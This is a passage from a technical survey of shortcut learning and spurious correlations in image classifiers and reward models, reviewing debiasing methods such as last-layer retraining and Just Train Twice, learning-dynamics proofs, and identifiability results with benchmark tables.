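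Conditional independence is much harder to test when the label is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time. An example from He and colleagues shows why. Two quantities that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third are independent once the third is known exactly, but any practical test would find them strongly dependent.

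The usual practical tests compare examples using kernels, which measure similarity. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced the best-known test. He et al. trace its frequent false alarms to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the variable held fixed. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) reduces these errors by splitting the data and using auxiliary data.

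The impossibility result does not apply to ordinary classification, where the label is discrete. Testing independence is still difficult there because C and S are parts of an image instead of columns in a table. Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, point out that tests detect dependence less well as the data gain dimensions. They replace the image with a short summary, the output of a network trained to predict possible shortcuts such as a patient's sex or the type of camera. Their proof that this replacement preserves the test's result generally requires that some network of the chosen kind could predict each relevant shortcut perfectly.

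Dependence is even harder to detect when some groups are rare. Waterbirds has so few training images of waterbirds on land that a test within the waterbird class could easily miss a weak dependence.

### A measurement that would settle the question

No one seems to have measured this dependence directly on natural photographs, but it would be feasible. One would cut the object out of each photograph, fill in the hole, and make two sets of images for each class. The first set would put every object back on its own background. The second would put it on the background of another photograph from the same class, which makes object and background independent given the label. One would then train a classifier for each class to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are equally large, the best possible classifier's logit is exactly r_y for that class, so the difference between the two classes' logits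 estimates the error from adding the evidence.

ImageNet-9, a version of the ImageNet photographs with nine broad classes, includes some of the images needed to test whether object and background are independent within a class. Its Mixed-Same images put each object on a background from the same class, and its Mixed-Rand images use a background chosen at random. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), the ten networks listed were between 6 and 22 points less accurate on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same. This shows that the networks used the background, but it doesn't test independence within a class, because both sets separate objects from their original backgrounds. That test also needs a set that puts each object back on its original background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) shows how to control such comparisons by pairing images in which the object has the same pixels, position and scale.

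A classifier might recognise the original pairs from matching light or shadows, even if the type of object is unrelated to the type of scene. The two parts would still be dependent given the label, but the dependence should be about equally strong in both classes and so mostly cancel in r₁ − r₀. If this difference is usually small compared with the shortcut's own logit, adding logits is safe on those photographs even though strict independence fails. If it is large, the shortcut's evidence overlaps or interacts with the core part's, and adding the two logits will give the wrong confidence and sometimes the wrong label.

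## Whether trained networks learn the core part anyway

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular debiasing method, assumes that ordinary training produces good core features but gives them too little weight. Just Train Twice, another popular method, assumes that a network learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes reveal which examples conflict with the shortcut. Both methods appeared before there was much theory to support their assumptions.

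### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change only these weights. Deep Feature Reweighting has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
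2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of examples in which every group is equally large, and compute their features.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

To test whether a network learns the core features, they trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

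| Agreement of background and label in training | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on them, so the biased networks could recognise birds almost as well as an unbiased one. But all these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Qiu, Kuang and Goel note in *Complexity Matters* that a network with random starting weights fails to learn the core feature of Waterbirds at all. The grey-background test may therefore show only that biased training preserves core features the network already had.

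A second test avoids this problem because the networks started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half as the shortcut, and a harder picture in its bottom half as the core part. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new last layer on balanced data. When the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, worst-group accuracy became high even if the halves had always agreed in training. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, the new layer worked well only if the halves had agreed in 99% or fewer of the training images. So the networks had not learned the core features when the shortcut was both perfectly predictive and much simpler than the core part.

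Retraining only the last layer increased a network's reliance on shape less than training the whole network did. On images where shape and texture indicate different classes, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Training twice

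Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes to decide which examples need more weight:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set several times in the training data, and train a second network on the result.

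The user chooses the T and number of repetitions that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The next table gives the original benchmark results for both methods, reported by Kirichenko and colleagues in 2022, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. The networks were ResNet-50 and BERT, both small by current standards.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO |
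|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Deep Feature Reweighting had an advantage over Just Train Twice because it fitted its last layer to the group-labelled validation examples, which Just Train Twice used only to choose settings. The results for Just Train Twice have also been hard to reproduce. In tests by Puli and colleagues, it scored 15 points lower on Waterbirds than originally reported.

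Liu and colleagues checked whether the error sets contained the right examples. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Their figures imply that about half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the correct answer. The early network probably misclassified these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of the method's gain on Waterbirds comes from correcting an imbalance between the classes.

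Swapping each example in the error set for a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). So the method needs the early network to find the right groups, which depends on when training stops. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training on both datasets.

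### Shortcuts of adjustable difficulty

Qiu, Kuang and Goel built artificial data in which they could control the difficulty of both the core part and the shortcut. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. One block of the list determines the label through a core function, another determines the value of the shortcut through a spurious function, and the rest is noise. The label and the shortcut value agree in a fraction λ of the examples. Core sufficiency and independence given the label both hold, so the best classifier does not need the shortcut.

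They used two kinds of function. A parity is the product of d of the numbers. Changing any one of them reverses the result, so knowing only some of them is no help. A staircase function is the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + ... + x₁x₂...x_d.

Here a network can learn the short terms first and use them to learn the longer ones. Both functions become harder as d grows, but parities much more so.

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on an unlimited supply of new examples. The network took longer to learn the core function when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core function caused a delay. Agreement rates below about 80% had little effect, but training time rose steeply above that. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly. But with a limited training set,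 slower learning meant lower final accuracy.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut and gives it the correct logit, log(λ/(1−λ)). That part then acts like the frozen bias-only model in product training, so an aligned example pushes the rest of the network towards the core function with strength 1 − λ, and a conflicting example does so with strength λ. Weighted by how common they are, the two kinds contribute λ(1 − λ) each. Without a shortcut the total would be ½, so the shortcut multiplies the early gradient for the core function by

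4λ(1 − λ).

This factor is 0.36 when agreement is 90%, and 0.04 when it is 99%.

### When the phases overlap

With parities, the network learned the shortcut first, relied on it for a while, and then learned the core function. Just Train Twice works well on such data because the early network's errors are mostly examples where the shortcut and the core function disagree. With staircase functions, the network learned parts of both functions at the same time, so its errors did not reliably identify those examples.

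Qiu and colleagues compared the guessed conflicting examples with the true ones on two difficult tasks. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples two sets share by the number that appear in either. In the first task, both functions were long staircases. In the second, the core part was a photograph of a cat or dog, and the shortcut was a photograph of a car or truck. The score stayed below 0.5 on both tasks, no matter when they stopped training the first network.

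The table converts their correlations into accuracy on balanced test data. The third column gives the best result from four methods that estimate which examples conflict, including Just Train Twice.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best guessing method | Last layer retrained on balanced data | Trained without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long staircases | 78% | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Cats and dogs | 69% | 58% | 78% | 85% |

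The guessing methods did worse than ordinary training on both tasks. Retraining the last layer helped but left a gap of about 7 points, which suggests the networks had only partly learned the core part.

### Separate groups of neurons

In the artificial data, the neurons divided into two subnetworks, one with large weights on the shortcut's numbers and the other with large weights on the core numbers. Retraining the last layer works by reducing that layer's weights on the first group. On the parity task, the average last-layer weight of the core neurons was 1.6 times that of the shortcut neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on data with the original correlation raised the ratio only to 3.6.

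This agrees with *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which attributes the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the retraining examples. Better features from a specialised training method seem to matter less. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that, once the last layer was refitted, features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from methods such as group DRO on several image and text tasks.

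The shortcut neurons usually persisted after the network had learned the core function when agreement was high, but they faded at 60% agreement. Barsbey and colleagues found that such neurons were less stable at a high learning rate. In their network for Colored MNIST, neurons that responded mainly to the digit tended to keep doing so, but those that responded mainly to colour did not.

There is some evidence that image networks also use separate neurons for core and spurious features. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to predict the bird and another to predict the background. The first gave large weights to 135 neurons and the second to 72, with only 6 in common.

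Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, found the two kinds of information harder to separate in networks not trained on Waterbirds. They ranked each network's features by how strongly each one responded to the bird compared with the background. With ResNet-50, using only the 100 most bird-focused features raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. This did not help with DINOv2, a more recent model that learned from unlabelled images, probably because its individual features mix bird and background.

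Last-layer retraining can still work when individual features mix bird and background, because a weighted sum can cancel the background's contribution across many features. Darbinyan and colleagues used group labels to learn a linear transformation that separates bird from background. With ResNet-50, a classifier on the bird part scored 78.7%, close to the 82.9% they got by training on balanced backgrounds.

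A more serious problem arises if the core information never reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that point. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to selected features from all layers.

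### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Qiu and colleagues assume that the network has already learned the shortcut and that its two subnetworks stay separate. LaBonte and Muthukumar, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training from the start. Each input has d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, and no linear rule combining them does either. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

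Core sufficiency and independence given the label hold here too. Gradient descent trains both layers of a two-layer network at once. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot gain by memorising them, whereas it does in the maximum-margin account of Puli and colleagues.

Training goes through three phases. Let η be the learning rate.

1. Phase Ia takes about √(log d / d) / η steps. Each neuron has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight, which may start with opposite signs. By the end of this phase, the shortcut weight has taken the sign of the output weight.
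2. Phase Ib takes about log log d / η steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the fixed amount that each step adds to them is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network follows the shortcut on almost every input.
3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The network now classifies aligned examples confidently, so they contribute little gradient and the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The gradient for the core weights shrinks exponentially as the shortcut weights grow, so the core weights stay close to their initial size.

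The main theorem covers extreme correlations, where the share of conflicting examples, 1 − λ, falls faster than 1/log d as d grows. It also requires a wide enough network, small initial weights and large batches. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, with probability at least 1 − d^−c, after roughly log(d)/η steps,

accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − d^−c

accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ d^−c.

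As d grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. An earlier proof showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut. The shortcut therefore keeps the network from learning the core part in the time it would otherwise take, but the theorem does not show that the network would never learn it with more training.

### Less extreme correlations

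The proof needs conflicting examples to be this rare only in Phase II. There the shortcut weight w changes at each step by approximately

η × w × (λ − σ(m)),

where m is the average margin from the shortcut and σ(m) is the corresponding confidence. If 90% of examples are aligned, w should stop growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut reaches 90%. The conflicting examples then still produce some gradient, which gives the core weights a chance to grow.

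LaBonte and Muthukumar tested whether networks learn the core part anyway in simulations with 100 inputs. With 10% conflicting examples and ten neurons, the core weights remained small. With a larger share of conflicting examples, several neurons began to learn the core part around step 500, and the networks could eventually classify both aligned and conflicting examples perfectly. The neurons again split into two subnetworks, and the network kept the shortcut.

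They also derive when the core weight overtakes the shortcut weight in a simplified model with one neuron. If the core weight has size w₀ when the shortcut weight settles, the time until this happens, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, is about

log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log(λ/(1 − λ)).

With w₀ = 0.01, this gives about 13 when 10% of examples conflict, 59 when 1% do and 404 when 0.1% do. The formula ignores interactions between neurons and the core weight's own effect on the margins, and there is still no proof for the full network. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary.

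### Memorisation scores and smaller training sets

Another 2026 analysis uses the order of learning to decide which training examples to keep. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi study very wide networks, whose training is approximately linear. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α the share of aligned examples. They prove that if

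β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

there is an initial period in which the expected margin is positive on every aligned example and negative on every conflicting one. With 95% aligned examples, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. With 60%, it must be more than five times as strong.

This creates a problem for dataset pruning, which uses a score for each example to select a small part of the training data. Many such scores depend on the loss during training. One is the cumulative loss, which takes less compute than the memorisation score it approximates. A memorisation score measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. When the network learns the shortcut first, these loss-based scores mostly reflect whether an example is aligned, and only weakly reflect how hard its core part is.

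Fazla and Hashemi therefore score the difficulty of each example's spurious and core parts separately. They first train a model to rely on the shortcut by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. An example's average loss under this model measures the difficulty of its spurious part. They then use this model as the bias-only model in product training of a second model, and the example's average loss under the second model measures the difficulty of its core part. On Waterbirds, the core score closely matched one from a network that was given only the birds.

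The method first keeps examples with a high spurious score, which are likely to conflict with the shortcut. If the quota allows more, it adds aligned examples, chosen to cover a range of core difficulty when the quota is small. Ordinary training on the selected tenth of the data gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
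| All data, classes balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Tenth with the largest early errors | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Tenth selected by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

Selecting by early errors alone, much as Just Train Twice does, worked well on Waterbirds but was worse than random selection on two other image datasets, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. A difficult core part can cause a high early loss, and so can a conflicting shortcut. The two-score method also beat Just Train Twice's published results of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 74.0% on Colored MNIST. Its lead on MetaShift was only about as large as the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds its average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

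### Choosing between the two repairs

Just Train Twice suits data in which the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core part and there are enough conflicting examples for the second network to learn from. The first network must train past Phase I but stop before it learns or memorises the conflicting examples. If the core part and the shortcut are about equally hard to learn, there may be no good stopping point.

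Deep Feature Reweighting does not depend on the order of learning, so it is the better choice when the phases overlap. It needs a network that has learned the core part, either from long enough training on the biased data or from pretraining. In the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse, the early network's errors would identify the conflicting examples almost perfectly, but its last layer would contain little core information to reweight. If every training example is aligned, Just Train Twice has no conflicting examples to find, but Deep Feature Reweighting can still work, provided the network has core features and a balanced set is available from elsewhere.

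Existing tests on large pretrained models don't show whether the core features come from pretraining or fine-tuning. An experiment could settle this by pairing a core part that pretraining cannot have taught, such as newly designed symbols, with a familiar shortcut, such as the background. Researchers would fine-tune the same model at agreement rates of 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 100%, with easier and harder symbols, and save copies throughout training. For each copy, they would fit a new last layer on the same balanced set and measure its worst-group accuracy. They would also measure how closely the copy's training errors match the examples where the shortcut and the core part conflict.

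Running the same last-layer test on the model before fine-tuning would give a lower reference point, and running it on a model fine-tuned without the correlation would give an upper one. If the biased models scored close to the upper point even at 99.9% agreement, the assumption behind Deep Feature Reweighting would hold for new core features as well as pretrained ones. If they stayed near the lower point and their errors closely matched the conflicting examples, Just Train Twice would be the better fix.

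## Whether the spurious part can be identified without being named

Deep Feature Reweighting needs balanced examples, and someone can balance them only after deciding which attribute is the shortcut. Methods that try to find the shortcut from inputs and labels alone need an additional assumption, because the data do not show which feature people want the model to use.

### A symmetry argument

When two features predict the label in a single training set, swapping the names "core" and "spurious" doesn't change the data. Any method that tells the two features apart must therefore use outside information or an assumption.

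Colored MNIST shows how this works. If we pool its two training environments, colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%:

| Digit | Colour | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% |

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes that both produce this table. In the original process, the digit is the core part and equally reliable in both environments. In the other, colour is the core part and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the digit matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The pooled examples alone are not enough to determine which process produced them.

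Lin and colleagues used the second process to build a new dataset, MCOLOR. They then tested several methods on shifted data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
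| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced environment inference, which trains an ordinary model, splits the data into two groups in which that model's output relates to the label as differently as possible, and looks for features that are stable across the groups. Here the ordinary model mostly followed colour, so the method discarded colour in both datasets, which was a mistake in MCOLOR. Learning from failure, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, still relied mainly on colour in both. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, did well on both.

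Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. For any data produced by core and spurious features, there is another process that produces the same distribution but has at least one of those spurious features in its core part.

Assuming that the core part C and the spurious part S are independent given the label doesn't help tell them apart, because the condition is the same if C and S are swapped. It can help to assume instead that the core part determines the label. In Waterbirds, the species always matches the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time, so this assumption identifies the bird as the core part. But the assumption fails in Colored MNIST, where neither feature determines the label, and it cannot rule out a shortcut that matches every training label.

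### What can break the symmetry

Each of the usual solutions adds something to the pooled data:

- **Several environments.** The core part must have the same relation to the label in all of them, and the shortcut must not. If nobody recorded the environments, the method in *ZIN* infers them from side information such as the time or place of each example.
- **A few balanced examples.** Whoever balances them must know the spurious attribute.
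- **Paired images.** Any difference between two pictures of the same object must be irrelevant to the label.
- **Human naming.** Someone lists the possible shortcuts, or writes a prompt that names one. *UNMASK* expresses each candidate as a yes-or-no rule and checks its association with the label on separate discovery and validation data. Such a check can remove coincidences, but not defining features such as webbed feet.
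- **Simplicity.** Just Train Twice relies on the belief that networks learn shortcuts first. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses this assumption when it has no labels for the shortcut. It trains a network on CelebA for a single pass and treats the predictions as labels for the spurious attribute.

Even with several environments, the core part may not be identifiable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number γ to measure how much environments differ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the mean of any spurious feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core part. When the environments differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to 1/(Eγ²), where E is the number of environments. Doubling γ therefore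 cuts this number to a quarter, as does having four times as many environments.

The same paper proves that the core part can be identifiable but impractical to find. Assuming a certain search problem is hard, there are datasets where exhaustive search would find the core part from a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm would.

### Why predictive strength is not enough

The spurious part can't be identified by predictive strength alone, because the core part is sometimes the weaker predictor. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, the digit is the core part and provides 0.19 bits of information about the label, while colour provides 0.39. The figures for MCOLOR are the same, but there colour is the core part.

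Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, found a similar problem in more realistic data. They used one dataset of film posters and plots labelled by genre, and two of actors expressing emotions. They classed features as core or spurious using their own taxonomy, then measured the mutual information between each group of features and the label. Several of the 20 most informative groups were mostly spurious. For film genres, the poster's appearance was more informative than several groups that were mostly core. In one emotion dataset, surface visual attributes were more informative than small facial movements.

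They also compared how well the core and spurious features separated the classes. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the difference was marginal, and the spurious features sometimes did as well or better. By Euclidean distance, the core features did consistently but modestly better. These analyses counted feature tags instead of using the images and sound directly, so they don't show how well a network could predict from either set. But they suggest that ranking features by predictive strength would not reliably find the shortcuts.

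### Two criteria for inferred groups

Environment inference can also fail when there are two shortcuts, even if its first model has learned only shortcuts. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two criteria that inferred groups must meet. Its analysis assumes independence given the label.

The first criterion, falsity exposure, applies to any feature h(S) computed from the spurious part. If P(Y | h(S), g) is the same in every group g, the criterion requires that h(S) not predict the label at all. Otherwise h(S) looks like a stable feature, and the best invariant model will use it.

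The second is label balance, which requires the same mix of labels in every group. Suppose the core part multiplies the odds of label 1 by 3. In a group with equal numbers of each label, the probability of label 1 is 75%. In a group where 80% of examples have label 1, the odds are 12 to 1, so the probability is about 92%. Without label balance, the core part would look unstable even though only the base rate differs between the groups.

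Splitting Colored MNIST by whether colour matches the label meets both criteria. If each image also has a patch that acts as a second, weaker shortcut, independent of colour and digit within each class, a model trained on these images still relies on colour, so environment inference splits the data the same way. The patch predicts the label equally well in both groups, so invariant learning keeps it.

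Chen and colleagues propose a method called SCILL to fix this:

1. Train a reference model that should predict the label from the spurious part alone.
2. Within each group (at first, the whole dataset), use a t-statistic to compare the reference model's outputs for the two labels. If they differ by more than a threshold, split the group at the median output, and repeat.
3. Weight each example by P(Y) / P(Y | g), so that every group has the same mix of labels.
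4. Train the main model with a penalty for instability across groups.

Suppose the classes are balanced and the reference model gives label 1 a probability of 85% for every example in a group. If that probability is correct, the shortcuts contain no further information about the label within the group. Weighting examples with label 1 by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 and those with label 0 by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 then balances the labels. These weights resemble the inverse probability weights of Do and colleagues, but use the reference model's output instead of a recorded attribute.

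Chen and colleagues prove that the best model under this objective satisfies separation if the reference model uses only the spurious part and predicts the label as well as that part allows. SCILL therefore still requires either someone who knows the shortcut or an ordinary model that happens to have learned little besides the shortcut.

The table gives accuracy on shifted digits with both shortcuts, where a model using only the digit would score about 75%. The columns differ in the kind of data used to choose the settings.

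| Method | In-distribution data | Inferred groups | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6% | – | 54.5% |
| Environment inference | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL without weights | 51.0% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

Environment inference beat ordinary training only when settings were chosen on shifted data. On HANS, with settings chosen on in-distribution data, SCILL scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for environment inference and 64.9% for ordinary training. The reference model for that test used hand-designed features of sentence structure.

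### Three methods without group labels

Three methods from 2025 look for shortcuts inside a trained network, using only class labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, assume that a neuron reflects a shortcut if it is more active when the network makes mistakes. For neuron i and class y, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified examples − median activation on correct examples.

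If δ is positive for any class, they set the neuron's output to zero, then retrain the last layer.

*ShortcutProbe*, by the same researchers, assumes instead that when examples from different classes get the same prediction, the features they share are probably shortcuts. For instance, a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird may share a water background with real waterbirds. The method learns a small set of directions in the network's features that preserve such predictions. It then retrains the last layer to classify well from the full features but badly from those directions alone.

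Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that the shortcut is strong enough to move conflicting examples towards the wrong class. They prove this for artificial data like that of Puli and colleagues, where the shortcut is B times as large as the core feature and matches the label y with probability ρ. The centre of class y is then at ((2ρ − 1)By, y). A conflicting example is closer to the other class's centre when

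(2ρ − 1)B² > 1,

while an aligned example is always closer to its own. At 95% agreement, B needs to be only 1.05, but at 60% it must be at least 2.24. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), uses this to separate the two groups within each class. It averages the groups' centres with equal weight, learns a transformation that moves examples towards this average, and retrains the classifier.

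All three report large gains in worst-group accuracy. The first row gives the range of their results for ordinary training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6–80.3% | 45.6–47.2% | 67.0–68.1% | 57.1–58.5% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |

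These results don't contradict the symmetry argument, since each method adds an assumption that suits these benchmarks. On MCOLOR, an ordinary network's mistakes are mostly digits with a misleading colour, so NeuronTune would probably suppress the colour neurons, although colour is the core part there. NSF still raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% when Li, Liu and colleagues swapped the label and the spurious attribute in CelebA, but that swap changes the labels, whereas the symmetry argument keeps them fixed.

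All three methods used held-out validation data to find the shortcuts. When NeuronTune used training data instead, its accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. ShortcutProbe gained little on Waterbirds from training data. The papers on these two methods suggest that networks memorise their training examples and so make few informative mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, validation data may also help because Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between backgrounds in the validation set, which gives a method balanced examples even without group labels.

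Some of the gain may not depend on finding the shortcut. In a test on chest X-rays, ShortcutProbe still helped when its directions were random.

Benchmark scores continued to improve in 2026. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) beats earlier methods without group labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points on four datasets. Gains are smaller when the model cannot change. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a frozen network as it makes predictions, raising worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

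*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its guarantee holds only if the spurious correlation is surprising, and the paper recommends that someone who knows the field decide whether to remove what the method finds.

### An identifiability theorem for reward models

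Ng and colleagues ask when unlimited data would determine the core features of a reward model. They treat a prompt and its response as an invertible function of two sets of hidden features, core (Z_C) and spurious (Z_S). In their first theorem, an observed marker, such as response length, depends on Z_S but is independent of Z_C.

The theorem requires enough variation with the marker. Any event that does not depend on Z_C alone must have different probabilities for at least two values of the marker. A model that matches the data distribution then recovers

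Ẑ_C = φ(Z_C), for some invertible function φ.

The recovered features contain all the information in Z_C and nothing else, but they may mix the individual features. For example, if the core features are clarity and correctness, the model might return their sum and difference. A reward model can work equally well with either pair.

If Z_S is continuous, the guarantee strictly applies only to markers with infinitely many values, although the paper says that two can be enough. Suppose Z_S is normally distributed with variance 1 and has a mean of 1 for one value of the marker and −1 for the other. The event that Z_S lies between −1 and 1 has the same probability in both cases, so the variation condition fails. A theorem of Lyapunov implies that some such event exists for any finite number of marker values.

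In a simulation with a two-valued marker, the true and recovered features still predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. On text with an artificial link between agreeing with the user and being correct, the method had a worst-case accuracy of 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model.

A second theorem replaces the marker with several human labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden features, and that both the features and the labellers' weights vary enough. The data then determine the features that all labellers use, again up to an invertible transformation. These shared features are the core features if every labeller uses every core feature and no spurious feature influences all labellers. If every labeller prefers longer answers, for example, length counts as core. The experiments tested only the version with a marker.

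### A test outside the benchmarks

Whether label-free methods work more widely depends on how often their assumptions hold in tasks that were not chosen for having a well-known shortcut. A good test would use many such tasks, including some where the core part is easier to learn than the shortcut. Researchers would collect test data from later periods or other places, and label the groups only after training.

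They would also have to choose all settings without group labels or shifted data. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training when its settings were chosen by average accuracy. NeuronTune chooses its settings by the sum of the absolute values of δ, which needs no group labels. The validation data should have the same mix of groups as the training data, because a balanced validation set provides outside information.

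Pairs of datasets like Colored MNIST and MCOLOR could serve as a check, since a method that receives only pooled data should not succeed on both. If it does, information about the shortcut has probably entered through the validation data or the choice of settings. On the natural tasks, the most useful figure would be how often each method does worse than ordinary training, because a user who cannot name the shortcut cannot easily tell when a method has removed the core part instead.

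## Several shortcuts at once, in image classifiers and reward models

The spurious part S can include several attributes, such as a background, a watermark and a camera type, and the two-part split still works as long as the core part C contains none of them. But many debiasing methods remove one named attribute from inputs that contain several. Khani and Liang showed in linear regression that this can increase a model's reliance on the shortcuts that remain. Researchers have since reported similar effects in image classifiers and in the reward models used to train language models, although some of their results have another explanation.

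### UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts, the background and a second object to the right of the car. The label is "urban" for body types such as sedans and hatchbacks, and "country" for trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

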